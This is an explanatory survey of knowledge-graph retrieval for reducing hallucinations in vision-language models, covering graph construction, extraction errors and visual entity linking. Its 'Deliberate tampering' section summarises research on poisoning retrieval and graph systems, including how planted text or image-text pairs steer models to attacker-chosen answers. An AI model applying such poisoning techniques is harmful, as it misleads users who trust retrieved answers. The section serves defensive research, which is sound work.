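# Retrieval from knowledge graphs as a way to reduce hallucinations in vision-language models

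## What the method is and which errors it can correct

Retrieval from a knowledge graph is a technique for reducing hallucinations, or false statements, in the output of vision-language models (VLMs). A VLM, which many papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, ask about landmarks and plants, and draft reports on medical scans. Hallucinations read as fluently as true statements. To reduce them, a program looks up facts about whatever the image shows and gives them to the VLM together with the image and the question. The facts come from a knowledge graph, a database of entities (people, places, diseases, products) joined by named relations.

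How much retrieval from a knowledge graph helps depends on which step in the vision-language model's conversion of an image into text caused the false statement.

### From picture to sentence

Most current VLMs have three parts (*LRCP*, 2026). A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors. A projector converts those vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the visual tokens and the question as input and generates the answer.

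*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 small squares, then averages neighbouring squares until 256 visual tokens remain. The language model receives only those 256 vectors from the image. The newer Gemma 4 allows up to 1,120 visual tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a 12-billion-parameter version with no separate vision encoder, in which a single matrix multiplication turns raw squares of the image into tokens.

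The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If V stands for the visual tokens, Q for the question and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

p(answer | V, Q) = p(y₁ | V, Q) × p(y₂ | V, Q, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | V, Q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything already written, so a wrong name early in the answer makes later errors more likely.

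A VLM can produce fluent but false text because of how it is trained. Developers commonly turn a language model into a VLM by training it on images with captions. As *LatentLens* (2026) describes it, this training minimises the sum of −log p(caption token | earlier tokens, image), so the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the words of the real caption. This objective rewards likely text. It does not explicitly check that the objects, attributes and positions in the text match the image, a point that *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) makes about VLMs in general. The training data also introduce errors. Web captions are often noisy, and language models wrote much of the instruction data, including descriptions that the images do not support.

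In *Beyond Generation* (Hossain, 2025), a small VLM with 2 billion parameters captioned a collection of mostly landmark photographs. The captions were fluent, but about 69% of the entities they mentioned were wrong or invented. Larger models do better, but they train on the same kind of objective.

### Two kinds of hallucination

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) divides the errors into two groups. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the image or other input, as when a VLM describes apples as peaches. A factuality hallucination contradicts facts about the world. For example, a VLM might correctly recognise Lalbagh Fort, a Mughal fort in Dhaka, but say that construction began in 1578 instead of 1678. This mistake could not be detected from the photograph alone.

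Researchers draw this boundary in different places. Chen and colleagues themselves classify two misreadings of images as factuality errors. In one, a VLM mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, and in the other, it calls lungs with COVID-19 healthy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broader survey, divides factuality errors into "intrinsic" ones, where the model misdescribes the image, and "extrinsic" ones, where the description is right but the added information is false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds similar overlaps in work on text-only models and concludes that researchers have not yet settled on common terms.

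The useful distinction for judging retrieval is between what the picture shows and what is true about the thing in it. By this distinction, the Louvre and lungs examples are faithfulness errors. *KnowHal* (2026), a test set for VLMs, makes a similar distinction. Some of its questions concern visible entities, attributes and relations, while its knowledge questions draw on Wikipedia facts about the entity in the picture.

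Retrieved facts directly address factuality errors. If the input contains the date 1678, the VLM only has to copy it. Retrieved facts help much less with faithfulness errors, because an entry on Lalbagh Fort doesn't record whether a man is standing at the gate in a given photograph. They can help indirectly, since a conflict between a draft answer and the graph may prompt a recheck of the image, and any reference pictures in the graph can be compared with it. But these methods all infer what is in the image from what is usually true, which can introduce new errors. The fort's entry mentions a mosque, so a VLM given that entry might describe a mosque in a photograph that shows only the gate.

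### Where factual answers go wrong

To answer a factual question about a picture, a model must identify what is shown and recall the relevant fact. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each step fails. They tested four open VLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions about plant and animal species, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. They first removed every question that any of the four models could answer when given a blank white image.

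For each remaining question, they asked the VLM whether the image showed the correct entity, then asked again with three false names. A model that said yes to the true name and no to the others had recognised the entity. If it still answered the original question wrongly, they repeated the question with the entity's name included. A correct answer then meant the model held the fact but could not retrieve it from the image. The ranges below cover the four models.

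| Outcome | Species | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Entity recognised, fact unknown | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Entity recognised, fact recalled only after the question names it | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Correct answer, best model | 20.8% | 34.9% |

Unknown facts are usually the largest group of errors, and the one retrieval addresses most directly. The models tested were small and the questions were chosen to be hard, so the shares do not carry over to the largest VLMs. The recognition check is also easier than the task a retrieval system faces, because the model only has to confirm a name it is given, while a retrieval system has to find the name itself.

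Vo and colleagues then predicted the type of failure for each question and supplied matching help: a repaired image, the entity's name, a reworded question or a relevant fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, and in most settings the facts contributed the largest share of the gain. GPT-5, a larger model, provided the help without using a graph, so the gain is evidence that having the right fact helps, whatever its source.

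Some VLMs fail to retrieve facts they hold because they identify the subject of a picture too late in their processing. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) tested 14 VLMs on factual questions about pictures, counting only those whose subject the VLM had already named correctly. Eleven of the 14 answered less accurately from the picture than their underlying language models did from text. Accuracy fell from 30% to 19% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open VLM, but only from 77% to 73% for GPT-4o. In the weaker models, the subject's identity takes shape in the middle layers of the network, after the early layers that look up facts about a name. Copying the early-layer results from the text model into three LLaVA models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when the results were copied to a random position.

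Telling the models to reason step by step, a much simpler remedy, also helped most of them. It raised the score of Pixtral-Large, a 124-billion-parameter VLM, from 56% to 71%. This complicates any claim for retrieval, because a system that adds "Lalbagh Fort is in Dhaka" to the input supplies a name as well as a fact, and for some questions the name alone would have been enough. A careful experiment needs a condition in which the VLM gets only the name.

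### Graphs, triples and the general formula

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding external material relevant to a query and giving it to the model before it answers. Document RAG retrieves text passages or whole documents. The graph version retrieves part of a knowledge graph instead.

*Knowledge Graphs Meet Multi-Modal Learning* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2024) defines a knowledge graph as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of statements. A statement that joins two entities is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity), for instance (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka). Other statements attach a value to an entity, such as 1678 as the year the fort's construction began. A hop is one step along a relation, and a subgraph is a retrieved part of the graph.

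A multimodal knowledge graph also contains images. In some graphs, an image is an attribute of an entity, as a date might be. In others, the image is itself an entity and can be at either end of a relation. Some recent systems attach image regions to both entities and relations. One example is *mKG-RAG* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which builds its graph from Wikipedia-style documents.

A scene graph looks similar to a knowledge graph, but it describes a single image, while a knowledge graph holds facts that remain true beyond any one image. A scene graph lists the visible objects and the relations between them, for instance (man, in front of, gate), usually with coordinates for each object. Software normally generates it from the image, so it can itself contain an object that is not there.

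Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *MKG-RAG-BENCH*, express the whole method in one line, which in plain words is

answer = VLM(query, Retriever(query, graph))

For a question about a photograph, the query is the photograph plus the question. The retriever uses this query to choose a subgraph, and the VLM uses it to write the answer. The only part of the graph the VLM receives is that subgraph, so facts elsewhere in the graph have no effect on the answer.

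### One question from start to finish

Hossain illustrates the triple format with (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka) and (Dhaka, capital of, Bangladesh). If a visitor photographs the fort and asks which country's capital it stands in, the answer requires both triples and can go wrong at five points.

1. **Recognition.** The system has to get from the picture to the name "Lalbagh Fort". Its builders modelled it on larger Mughal forts such as the Red Fort in Delhi, and a VLM may confuse the two. Every later step can then work perfectly on the wrong building and produce "India".

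2. **Entity linking.** The system matches the name to an entry in the graph. "Lalbagh" is also a botanical garden in Bengaluru, India, and a neighbourhood of Dhaka. A link to the garden leads to the wrong country. A link to the neighbourhood leads to the right one by luck, and a test that scores only final answers would not notice.

3. **Retrieval.** The path runs one hop from the fort to Dhaka and a second hop from Dhaka to Bangladesh. A retriever that stops after one hop returns no country. One that returns everything within two hops buries the useful triples under facts about the fort's founder, its tomb and the rest of the city.

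4. **The graph's contents.** A triple may be missing, out of date or misleading. Dhaka was once the capital of Mughal Bengal, and a graph without dates could hold that triple beside the modern one. Hossain's own sample facts include (Lalbagh Fort, religious structure, mosque), although the mosque is only one building in the complex.

5. **Answering.** The system writes the two triples into the input and the VLM should answer "Bangladesh". It may instead stop at "Dhaka", or repeat an association from training that the triples contradict. Disagreement between retrieved facts, training and image is called a knowledge conflict.

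Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 59% of the time. A strong current VLM may well answer this question without retrieval, since the fort is famous. Retrieval helps more with obscure or recent facts, such as the date of a stadium's latest renovation, an example from Yuan and colleagues.

### Where the method came from

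Knowledge graphs are older than vision-language models. Chen and colleagues date them to around 2007, with projects such as DBpedia and Freebase, and note that Google added them to its search results in 2012. In 2019 Kenneth Marino and colleagues published OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require facts the images don't show. Answering such questions is now called knowledge-based visual question answering. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020, for text only.

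By 2022 researchers were retrieving passages to answer questions about images. Two harder tests, Encyclopedic VQA and InfoSeek, followed in 2023 and ask for detailed facts about a wide range of Wikipedia entities. GraphRAG, a 2024 system for text, used a language model to build a knowledge graph from documents and then grouped related entities to help summarise the documents. Versions that handle images followed. Retrieval from multimodal knowledge graphs is still new, and in August 2026 Wang and colleagues presented their test set as the first for it.

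### The case for a graph over passages

Document RAG is simpler to set up, so a graph has to earn its extra cost. Its supporters make three main claims.

The first is compactness. Yuan and colleagues argue that passages bring in irrelevant and even misleading text, while a graph gives the same knowledge in condensed form. The visitor's question needs only two short triples, while an encyclopedia article on the fort runs to many paragraphs. However, a bare triple leaves out when a fact held and how certain it is, which a sentence can include.

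Supporters also cite the advantage that a graph states relations explicitly, whereas Wang and colleagues describe text collections as noisy, fragmented and weakly connected. A graph links the fort to Dhaka and Dhaka to Bangladesh, so a retriever can get from the fort to the country even though the question mentions neither the city nor the country. This works only if the graph contains those links, and Yuan and colleagues concede that ready-made multimodal graphs mostly cover common entities.

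The remaining claim is traceability. Hossain stresses that each step of a graph-based system leaves an output that a person can inspect. That person can see which triples reached the VLM, but this doesn't show whether the VLM relied on them. They can trace a triple back to its source only if the graph recorded the source. Retrieved text passages can also carry citations.

A fair test would give one VLM the same facts as passages and as triples, and early results suggest that such controls matter. When Wang and colleagues connected an existing medical graph to VLMs and tested them on two standard sets of questions about medical images, every retrieval method did worse than no retrieval, which they attribute to missing and irrelevant facts. Retrieval did help on the general-knowledge part of their own test set, where each question comes from a triple in the graph. GPT-5 matched the reference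 answer exactly 5.0% of the time without retrieval and 16.8% with the best retriever. But five triples picked at random also raised the score, to 9.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that relevant triples sometimes turned up by chance. However, the chance that five triples drawn from 25,517 include the right one is about 1 in 5,000, so most of that rise must have another cause. Perhaps the triples helped the model match the form of the reference answers.

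## Building a graph from text and images

A retriever can return only what the graph contains. Designers can adopt an existing graph or have a model extract a new one from documents. The medical graph that lowered scores in Wang and colleagues' tests was an existing one. An extracted graph can cover exactly the documents a task needs, but it also stores the mistakes the model made during extraction.

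### Ready-made graphs

Wikidata, a general-purpose graph that volunteers edit, has entries for more than 100 million things. Its statements can include start and end dates and a reference, so Wikidata can record that Dhaka was the capital of Mughal Bengal without implying that it still is. Coverage depends on what the editors are interested in, so a famous fort may have dozens of statements while a village mosque has only a name and coordinates.

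In medicine, a common starting point is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. It merges many medical vocabularies, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are linked to the same concept, and it records relations between concepts. UMLS can supply facts about a disease once a system has named it, but it contains no scans, so it can't help the system recognise that disease in an image.

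Multimodal graphs add pictures, but they are much smaller. Chen and colleagues list 22 of them from 2013 to 2023, including these six:

| Graph | Year | Size | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 2016 | 108,000 images | Photo collections, with labelled objects and relations |
| IMGpedia | 2017 | 2.6 million entities, 15 million images | DBpedia, Wikimedia Commons |
| MMKG | 2019 | 45,000 entities, 37,000 images | Freebase, DBpedia, YAGO, image search |
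| Richpedia | 2020 | 2.8 million entities, 2.9 million images | Wikidata, Wikimedia, image search |
| TIVA-KG | 2023 | 440,000 entities, 1.7 million images | ConceptNet (everyday concepts), image search |
| MMpedia | 2023 | 2.7 million entities, 19.5 million images | DBpedia, image search |

Some builders labelled the contents of existing images, which yields mostly the same common objects. Most took the entities in a text graph and searched for matching pictures. That works for "dog" but not for "mind" or "texture", which no photograph clearly shows. Two of the newer graphs attach many pictures to each concept but leave most concepts unconnected, so a retriever can't move from one fact to the next.

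Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Vision to Language*, compared two existing graphs, MMKG and Visual Genome, with one they extracted from the training questions of ScienceQA, a school science dataset. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only language model, answered 74.7% of ScienceQA's test questions correctly without a graph, 73.5% with MMKG, 75.1% with Visual Genome and 83.2% with the extracted graph. Much of the extracted graph's advantage may come from its closeness to the test questions. The pictures contributed little, since the model scored 83.0% with a graph extracted from the text alone.

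### From an article to a graph in mKG-RAG

The mKG-RAG system of Yuan and colleagues turns each article and its images into a separate graph. Llama 3.2 Vision, a VLM with 11 billion parameters, reads the text and does the matching. A smaller specialised model, EGTR, produces the scene graphs. The system builds each article's graph once, before anyone asks a question.

Suppose the article is about Lalbagh Fort and one section has a photograph of the fort's mosque and tomb.

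1. A program splits the article into pieces. It cuts or joins sections without images to reach a set length, but keeps a section with images whole, so that the photograph stays with the text about it.

2. The VLM lists the entities in each piece, with a name, a type and a description for each. It also lists the relations between them, with a short explanation and a strength from 0 to 10. Here it might produce "mosque", "tomb of Bibi Pari" and a relation explaining that the mosque stands west of the tomb.

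3. EGTR finds the objects in the photograph, draws a rectangle around each one and predicts a category for it. It also predicts relations between objects. The result might be "building", "building" and "near", with no names.

4. The VLM receives the photograph and both graphs, written out as text. Each object appears only as an identifier, a category and the coordinates of its rectangle, so the VLM can check all the objects at once without a separate crop of each. It looks for the textual entity that best fits the whole picture, then for matches to single objects and relations. It ignores objects that have no counterpart in the text.

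5. The system attaches the matched regions to the text graph. If n and e stand for an entity and a relation from the text, and v and r for an object and a relation from the image, the matches form the set M = {(n, v), …} ∪ {(e, r), …}. The region of v becomes an attribute of n. For a relation, the system merges the rectangles of the two objects into one region, so "west of" would carry the part of the photograph that shows both buildings.

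6. A program merges identical entities and relations across the pieces of the article. It never merges across articles at this stage. When a question arrives, the system temporarily joins the graphs of the ten articles that best match it.

The graph therefore contains triples only for what the text mentions. It leaves out a man who happened to be standing by the tomb in the photograph, which is fine for a graph meant to store lasting facts. But it also leaves out lasting details that only the photograph shows, such as the number of domes.

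Yuan and colleagues tested which articles the system retrieved and how often its final answers were right. They didn't count false triples or wrong matches, so their results provide little evidence about the graph's accuracy. They also compared only the work needed to answer each question, not the work of building the graph, which for their larger collection means processing 2 million Wikipedia pages.

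### Matching by clusters in MMGraphRAG

*MMGraphRAG* (Wan, 2025) turns a PDF document into a single graph of its text and pictures, treating visual objects as entities in their own right. A segmentation program cuts each picture into regions, and a VLM describes them. The VLM then extracts entities and relations, including ones that an ordinary object detector would miss, such as a social relation between two people. The system also adds an entity for each picture as a whole.

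It then has to work out which visual entity corresponds to which textual one. It gathers candidates from the passage around the picture and the passages immediately before and after. To shorten this list, it uses spectral clustering, which groups items by how strongly they connect. For two textual entities p and q, the strength of the connection is

A(p, q) = similarity(p, q) × weight(p, q)

The similarity is measured between numerical representations of the two descriptions. The weight is a language model's rating of how important the relation between the two entities is, or 1 if they have no relation. D is a diagonal matrix that holds each entity's total connection strength. In its basic form, the method computes L = D − A and takes the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors give each entity coordinates that place strongly connected entities close together.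 For n candidates, MMGraphRAG keeps about √n coordinates and looks for dense groups of entities. It assigns the visual entity to the group that contains its nearest textual neighbour, and a language model picks the match from that group.

Wan tested this step directly on 1,114 known matches from news articles, academic papers and novels. Spectral clustering led to the right match 51.8% of the time. The next best clustering methods reached 45.2%, and a language model that proposed its own candidates reached 27.1%. Accuracy was 73.3% for academic papers but 31.2% for novels.

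Bad matches can increase hallucinations. In another experiment, Wan replaced the clustering with a simple similarity threshold and asked questions about academic papers. On questions that the document could not answer, accuracy fell by 9.7% with the threshold and rose by 18.2% with the full method. The correct response to these questions is to decline, so a wrong response is usually an invented answer.

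The tests of the whole system are harder to interpret. On DocBench, which asks about 229 PDF documents, MMGraphRAG answered up to 77.5% of the questions correctly, while document RAG reached at most 61.0%. But MMGraphRAG also passes up to three pictures to a VLM when it answers, and document RAG retrieves only text, so the gap doesn't show how much the graph itself helps. On MMLongBench, which uses longer documents, a text-only graph handled 78.5% of the unanswerable questions correctly and MMGraphRAG at most 59.2%. Part of that difference may be because a system with less information declines to answer more often.

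MMGraphRAG also keeps visual entities that match nothing in the text, and fills in their descriptions from context. If an article about Hurricane Ian shows a flooded street, the entry can become "a neighbourhood in Florida flooded by Hurricane Ian". That description is probably right, but it is a guess, and the graph stores it in the same form as something observed in the image.

### Captions instead of annotations in VaLiK

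VaLiK, the system behind Liu and colleagues' ScienceQA results, converts images into text before building a graph. It takes a collection of images, with or without accompanying text, and produces a graph of textual triples with pointers to the image files. Its developers call it annotation-free because it needs no human captions and no hand-labelled examples for training an extractor.

Three VLMs work in sequence. Each receives the image and the previous model's description, and writes a fuller one. Longer descriptions contain more invented details, so a filter follows. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable vectors, to score each stretch of the description, usually about a sentence:

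α = (image vector · text vector) / (‖image vector‖ × ‖text vector‖)

The system deletes every stretch with α below a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.20 for ScienceQA and 0.25 for their other test. A language model then converts the rest into triples.

In principle, this filter removes faithfulness hallucinations before they reach the graph. Liu and colleagues didn't count how many it removed, but they compared answers with and without it. For a graph built only from images, the filter raised average accuracy on ScienceQA from 78.1% to 78.9%, but lowered accuracy on the natural science questions from 80.1% to 79.1%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the descriptions of simple diagrams were already short and that the filter cut sentences the model needed. When the graph also included text, the filter raised the average more, from 80.6% to 83.2%.

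In the other test, CrisisMMD, models classify social media posts about disasters. The image-only graph raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, which can't process images, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Two VLMs gained between 1.8 and 3.6 points from VaLiK's graphs. Turning images into triples therefore helped the VLMs modestly, and neither test measured how often the models made unsupported statements.

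### Training the extractor in MMKG-R1

Wan concedes that a strong model can hide faults in a graph by answering well despite them. *MMKG-R1* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example in which the graph stores the wrong profit for a company but the right revenue. The correct revenue entry can still lead the retriever to the source image, where the VLM reads the true profit. But the system fails later, when someone asks for the revenue of the company with a profit of $20 million and it can't find that company.

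Their system, from October 2026, therefore trains the extractor on the quality of its graphs. The extractor is a VLM with 4 billion parameters. It takes one passage, image or table at a time, without the question, and outputs entities and triples. Fixed software assembles these into a graph and links each triple to its source.

The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better attempts more likely. The extractor processes each source four times, which gives four candidate graphs for a training question. It then receives three kinds of reward:

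- Deducibility is 0 if the evidence retrieved from the graph can't support a correct answer. It is 0.5 if the evidence as a whole is sufficient but the triples leave a gap or contradict each other, and 1 if the triples are sound as well.
- Source-grounded quality is 1 if an extraction contains no material error and covers the main content of its source, and 0 otherwise.
- Graph readiness is 1 if the output follows the required format and contains at least one usable entity or fact, and 0 otherwise.

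A larger VLM judges deducibility and source-grounded quality, and simple rules decide graph readiness. When it judges source-grounded quality, the larger VLM doesn't see the question, so it can penalise an error that would leave this particular answer unchanged. The combined training signal for an attempt is

A = A_D + λ_Q × A_Q + λ_R × A_R

where A_D, A_Q and A_R measure how far the attempt's deducibility, source-grounded quality and graph readiness differ from the average of the competing attempts. The λ values set the weights of the last two. The quality reward applies only when all four candidate graphs have the same deducibility score, of 0.5 or 1.

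Wu and colleagues then tested the same answering model with graphs from the trained and the untrained extractor. Training the extractor raised accuracy by 0.4 to 5.0 percentage points in all nine combinations of three question sets and three retrieval methods. On MultiModalQA, whose questions combine text, tables and images, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 38.1% with one retrieval method. Wu and colleagues also trained an extractor by rewarding correct final answers. On MultiModalQA with another retrieval method, this training lowered accuracy from 40.8% to 38.5%, while MMKG-R1 reached 42.5%.

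These tests support rewarding the graph directly. But they still score answers, so they don't show how many false triples the training removed. The judge is also a VLM, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards are only as reliable as its judgments.

### Errors that become stored facts

Extraction errors are easy to miss because people rarely read the graph. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that in popular graph-based systems, these errors go unnoticed until they cause wrong answers, and it proposes separate checks for each stage.

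Dropping a "not" during extraction can add a false triple to the graph. In an example from *LinearRAG* (2025), a sentence denying that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity becomes the triple (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). Nothing in the stored triple distinguishes it from a true one. *LinearRAG* also points out that extractors read one passage at a time, so they don't reconcile contradictory triples from different passages.

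Extractors also add information that is not in the text. *GraphMERT* (2025) describes a language model that misread the relations in UMLS and filled in its own background knowledge while building a medical graph. This undermines the purpose of retrieval, because the graph then returns a model's own background knowledge as if it were outside evidence.

Published error rates vary with the material and with what counts as an error. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 triples that a language model had extracted for research questions and found 2.4% of them faulty. Only 0.65% had no basis in the source. The other faulty triples went somewhat beyond the source or distorted it, for instance by reversing cause and effect. At that overall rate, a graph of a million triples would contain about 24,000 faulty ones. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites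 a test in which even frontier models struggled to recover an accurate graph from documents. Wan's matching results suggest that the task is even harder with images.

The effect of such errors depends on the retriever. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) added false triples to text graphs or removed true ones, at rates from 10% to 50%. Existing systems got worse as the rate rose. The accuracy of a retriever designed to tolerate errors stayed nearly steady when the changes were close to the entities in the question, but fell when they were spread across the whole graph.

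One remedy is to delete doubtful triples. *Less is More* (2025) uses a language model to score each triple and drops those below a threshold. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) reports that deleting 40% of the triples, starting with the least common types, slightly raised accuracy, which suggests that many of the deleted triples were noise. However, a filter that favours common patterns may also delete unusual true facts, which a VLM is least likely to have learned in training.

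Al Farib, Meem and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Knowledge Graph Construction for Multi-Lecture Educational Reasoning*, instead require evidence for every entry. They built a graph from three lecture videos on neural networks. The VLM had to support each concept and relation with a quotation, and the graph also recorded the lecture, the time and the video frame, so a person can trace any entry to its source. Automatic checks of the evidence, the format and the model's stated confidence kept 88% of the concept mentions and 78% of the relations. But they had no human-checked answers to compare the graph with, and they warn that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that an entry is true. The false Einstein triple could pass such a check, because the sentence it came from is in the source.

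A graph can't repair unreliable documents either. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) tested models on retrieved documents containing noise, meaning inaccurate or irrelevant material. GPT-4o-mini did better with a graph than with ordinary retrieval only at the lowest noise level, 20%. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, clearly benefited from the graph.

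### Gaps, stale facts and namesakes

Yuan and colleagues extracted their own graphs to cover rare entities, but these graphs can only cover what is in their source documents, which were 2 million Wikipedia pages for one test and 100,000 for the other. Visual knowledge is even sparser. VaLiK's ScienceQA graph had about 14,000 entities and 18,000 relations from text, but only 3,000 concepts and 1,000 relations from images.

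Facts also go out of date. Chen and colleagues list outdated and conflicting values among the standard problems of combining sources. MMKG, published in 2019, draws on Freebase, which Google closed to new edits in 2015. A graph extracted from documents is only as current as those documents. mKG-RAG is easier to update, since a change to one article requires rebuilding only that article's graph. But another article may still give the old value, and if the triples have no dates, the system can't use them to choose between the two values.

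*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports this problem with UK building rules, where several official editions of one provision can coexist. The system tested, LightRAG, retrieves text passages together with parts of an extracted graph. LightRAG was given two questions about which document a value belonged to, and it failed to name the governing document for either one with any of the three versions of its index. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but using the wrong edition can lead to a stair being built to the wrong width.

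MMGraphRAG merges textual entities that have the same name, which can cause a different error. If a document calls both the fort and the botanical garden "Lalbagh", the graph could attribute the garden's tropical plants to the fort. mKG-RAG avoids most of these errors by keeping one graph per article, but they can recur when it joins the ten retrieved graphs, if those include both places.

Merging too little is also harmful. Al Farib and colleagues' graph still has separate entries for "weight" and "weights", and for "cost" and "loss function", so facts about one don't lead to facts about the other. *Less is More* proves that if a system never merges mentions of the same entity, the passages' graphs stay disconnected and retrieval amounts to picking separate triples, as an ordinary retriever would. Any advantage over ordinary retrieval must come from merging, so builders who skip it to avoid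 confusing namesakes lose that advantage.

### Deliberate tampering

Anyone who can change the source documents can change the graph. Researchers call this poisoning, and several groups have measured its effects.

A graph provides some protection against poisoning designed for document RAG. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on document RAG and on two graph-based systems, using four sets of questions. It succeeded in 70% to 97% of cases against document RAG and 57% to 68% against the graph-based systems. They suggest that extraction drops some of the false material and that retrieval favours well-connected entities. But an attack designed for graphs succeeded in up to 98% of cases, partly because one false relation can affect many questions. This second attack remained effective when they used the model's own knowledge as a check, reworded the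 questions or tested the reasoning for consistency.

In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed less than 0.05% of the words in a source text, and the accuracy of the system built from it fell from 95% to 50%. A more targeted attack produced the wrong answer they had chosen in 93% of attempts. The existing detection methods they tried missed both attacks.

Retrieval that includes images is vulnerable too. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added five false image-and-text pairs to a collection of 481,782 and, in up to 98% of cases, made VLMs give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The system under attack retrieved pairs directly, without a graph. None of these experiments attacked a graph with image regions, but such a graph takes in both text and pictures, so it is presumably open to both kinds of tampering.

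He's thesis reports much lower success rates. Planted text produced the attacker's value for 33 of 150 questions about building rules (22%), and an attack aimed at the graph did so for 22 (15%). The rates are lower partly because the thesis counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the false value and omits the true one, whereas Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success when the attacker has no particular answer in mind. The wrong answers were hard to spot by tone, since poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3.

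The thesis also shows why a low attack rate can be misleading. A defence that checked each answer against its cited evidence stopped most attacks, but it did so by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and it lowered accuracy on clean ones by up to 74 percentage points. Excluding passages from unregistered documents worked better and didn't measurably reduce accuracy on clean questions. However, text from unregistered documents, including false text, still reached the model through LightRAG's descriptions of entities and relations, which don't record which document they came from. When a genuine amendment was left off the register, its wording reached the model this way in 14 of 16 measurable cases.

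The thesis therefore recommends that operators authenticate documents before a system extracts anything from them. Records of origin help if a bad document gets in anyway. MMKG-R1 ties every triple to its source, and mKG-RAG keeps a separate graph for each article, so an operator of either system could find and remove what the bad document contributed.

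## Finding the right facts for an image and a question

A knowledge graph stores facts under the names of entities, but someone who asks about a photograph often doesn't know the name. In "Who designed this building?", "this building" could refer to any building in the graph. A retrieval system therefore has to identify the building from the image before it can look up the designer. If it misidentifies the building, it may retrieve accurate facts about the wrong one.

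### From pixels to an entry in the graph

The wording of such a question helps little in finding the right entry. Yuan and colleagues measured this with recall@k, here the share of questions whose correct Wikipedia article is among the first k results. On Encyclopedic VQA, CLIP's recall@10 was 6.4% when it compared the question with the articles' text and 36.2% when it compared the photograph with the articles' pictures.

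Besides guiding retrieval, an entity's name helps a VLM answer the question. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) reports that VLMs answered 84.7% of factual questions correctly when the text named the entity, but only 42.1% when an image showed it. The gap was widest for handwritten digits, at 98.7% with text and 31.3% with images.

Visual entity linking matches something in a picture to its entry in a knowledge base. *ModalSearcher* (2026), which links pictures to Wikipedia articles, divides the work into three tasks. Recognition proposes names for everything that might be in the picture. Linking searches Wikipedia for each name and selects an article. Verification then compares images to decide whether the article is about the thing in the picture. For a photograph of Lalbagh Fort, linking has to rule out the botanical garden with a similar name, and verification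 has to rule out the Red Fort. The system keeps a link only if it passes both linking and verification.

VLMs identify the subject of an image much more accurately when they can choose from a list of names. In *Ground Then Rank* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 correctly named the subjects of pictures from Encyclopedic VQA 23.4% of the time without candidate names and 58.0% of the time with them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, improved from 45.8% to 73.2% on InfoSeek.

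The list has to contain the right name, though. Ma and colleagues used EVA-CLIP, a large relative of CLIP, to find the 20 articles whose pictures looked most like the photograph. On Encyclopedic VQA, the correct article was among the 20 for 48.8% of questions but came first for only 13.4%. When the VLM chose among the names and the sections of the chosen articles were then ranked, the correct article came first for 35.5% of questions. Better choices from the same 20 names could not have raised this above 48.8%.

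Picture matching misses so many articles because it measures appearance. The same building can look different at night or from behind, while two species of bird can look nearly identical. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a white-necked raven, for which EVA-CLIP returned several similar-looking birds and ranked the correct species fifth.

Their remedy, KBMR, is a retriever that they trained to recognise identity. It is a VLM that they instruct to summarise an image in one word, and they use its internal state at that point as the vector for the image. For each training image, EVA-CLIP finds the 50 most similar pictures of other entries. A second VLM then judges whether each one shows the same entity. If z_yes and z_no are the scores it gives to the words "yes" and "no", the weight for a picture is

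w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no) / γ))

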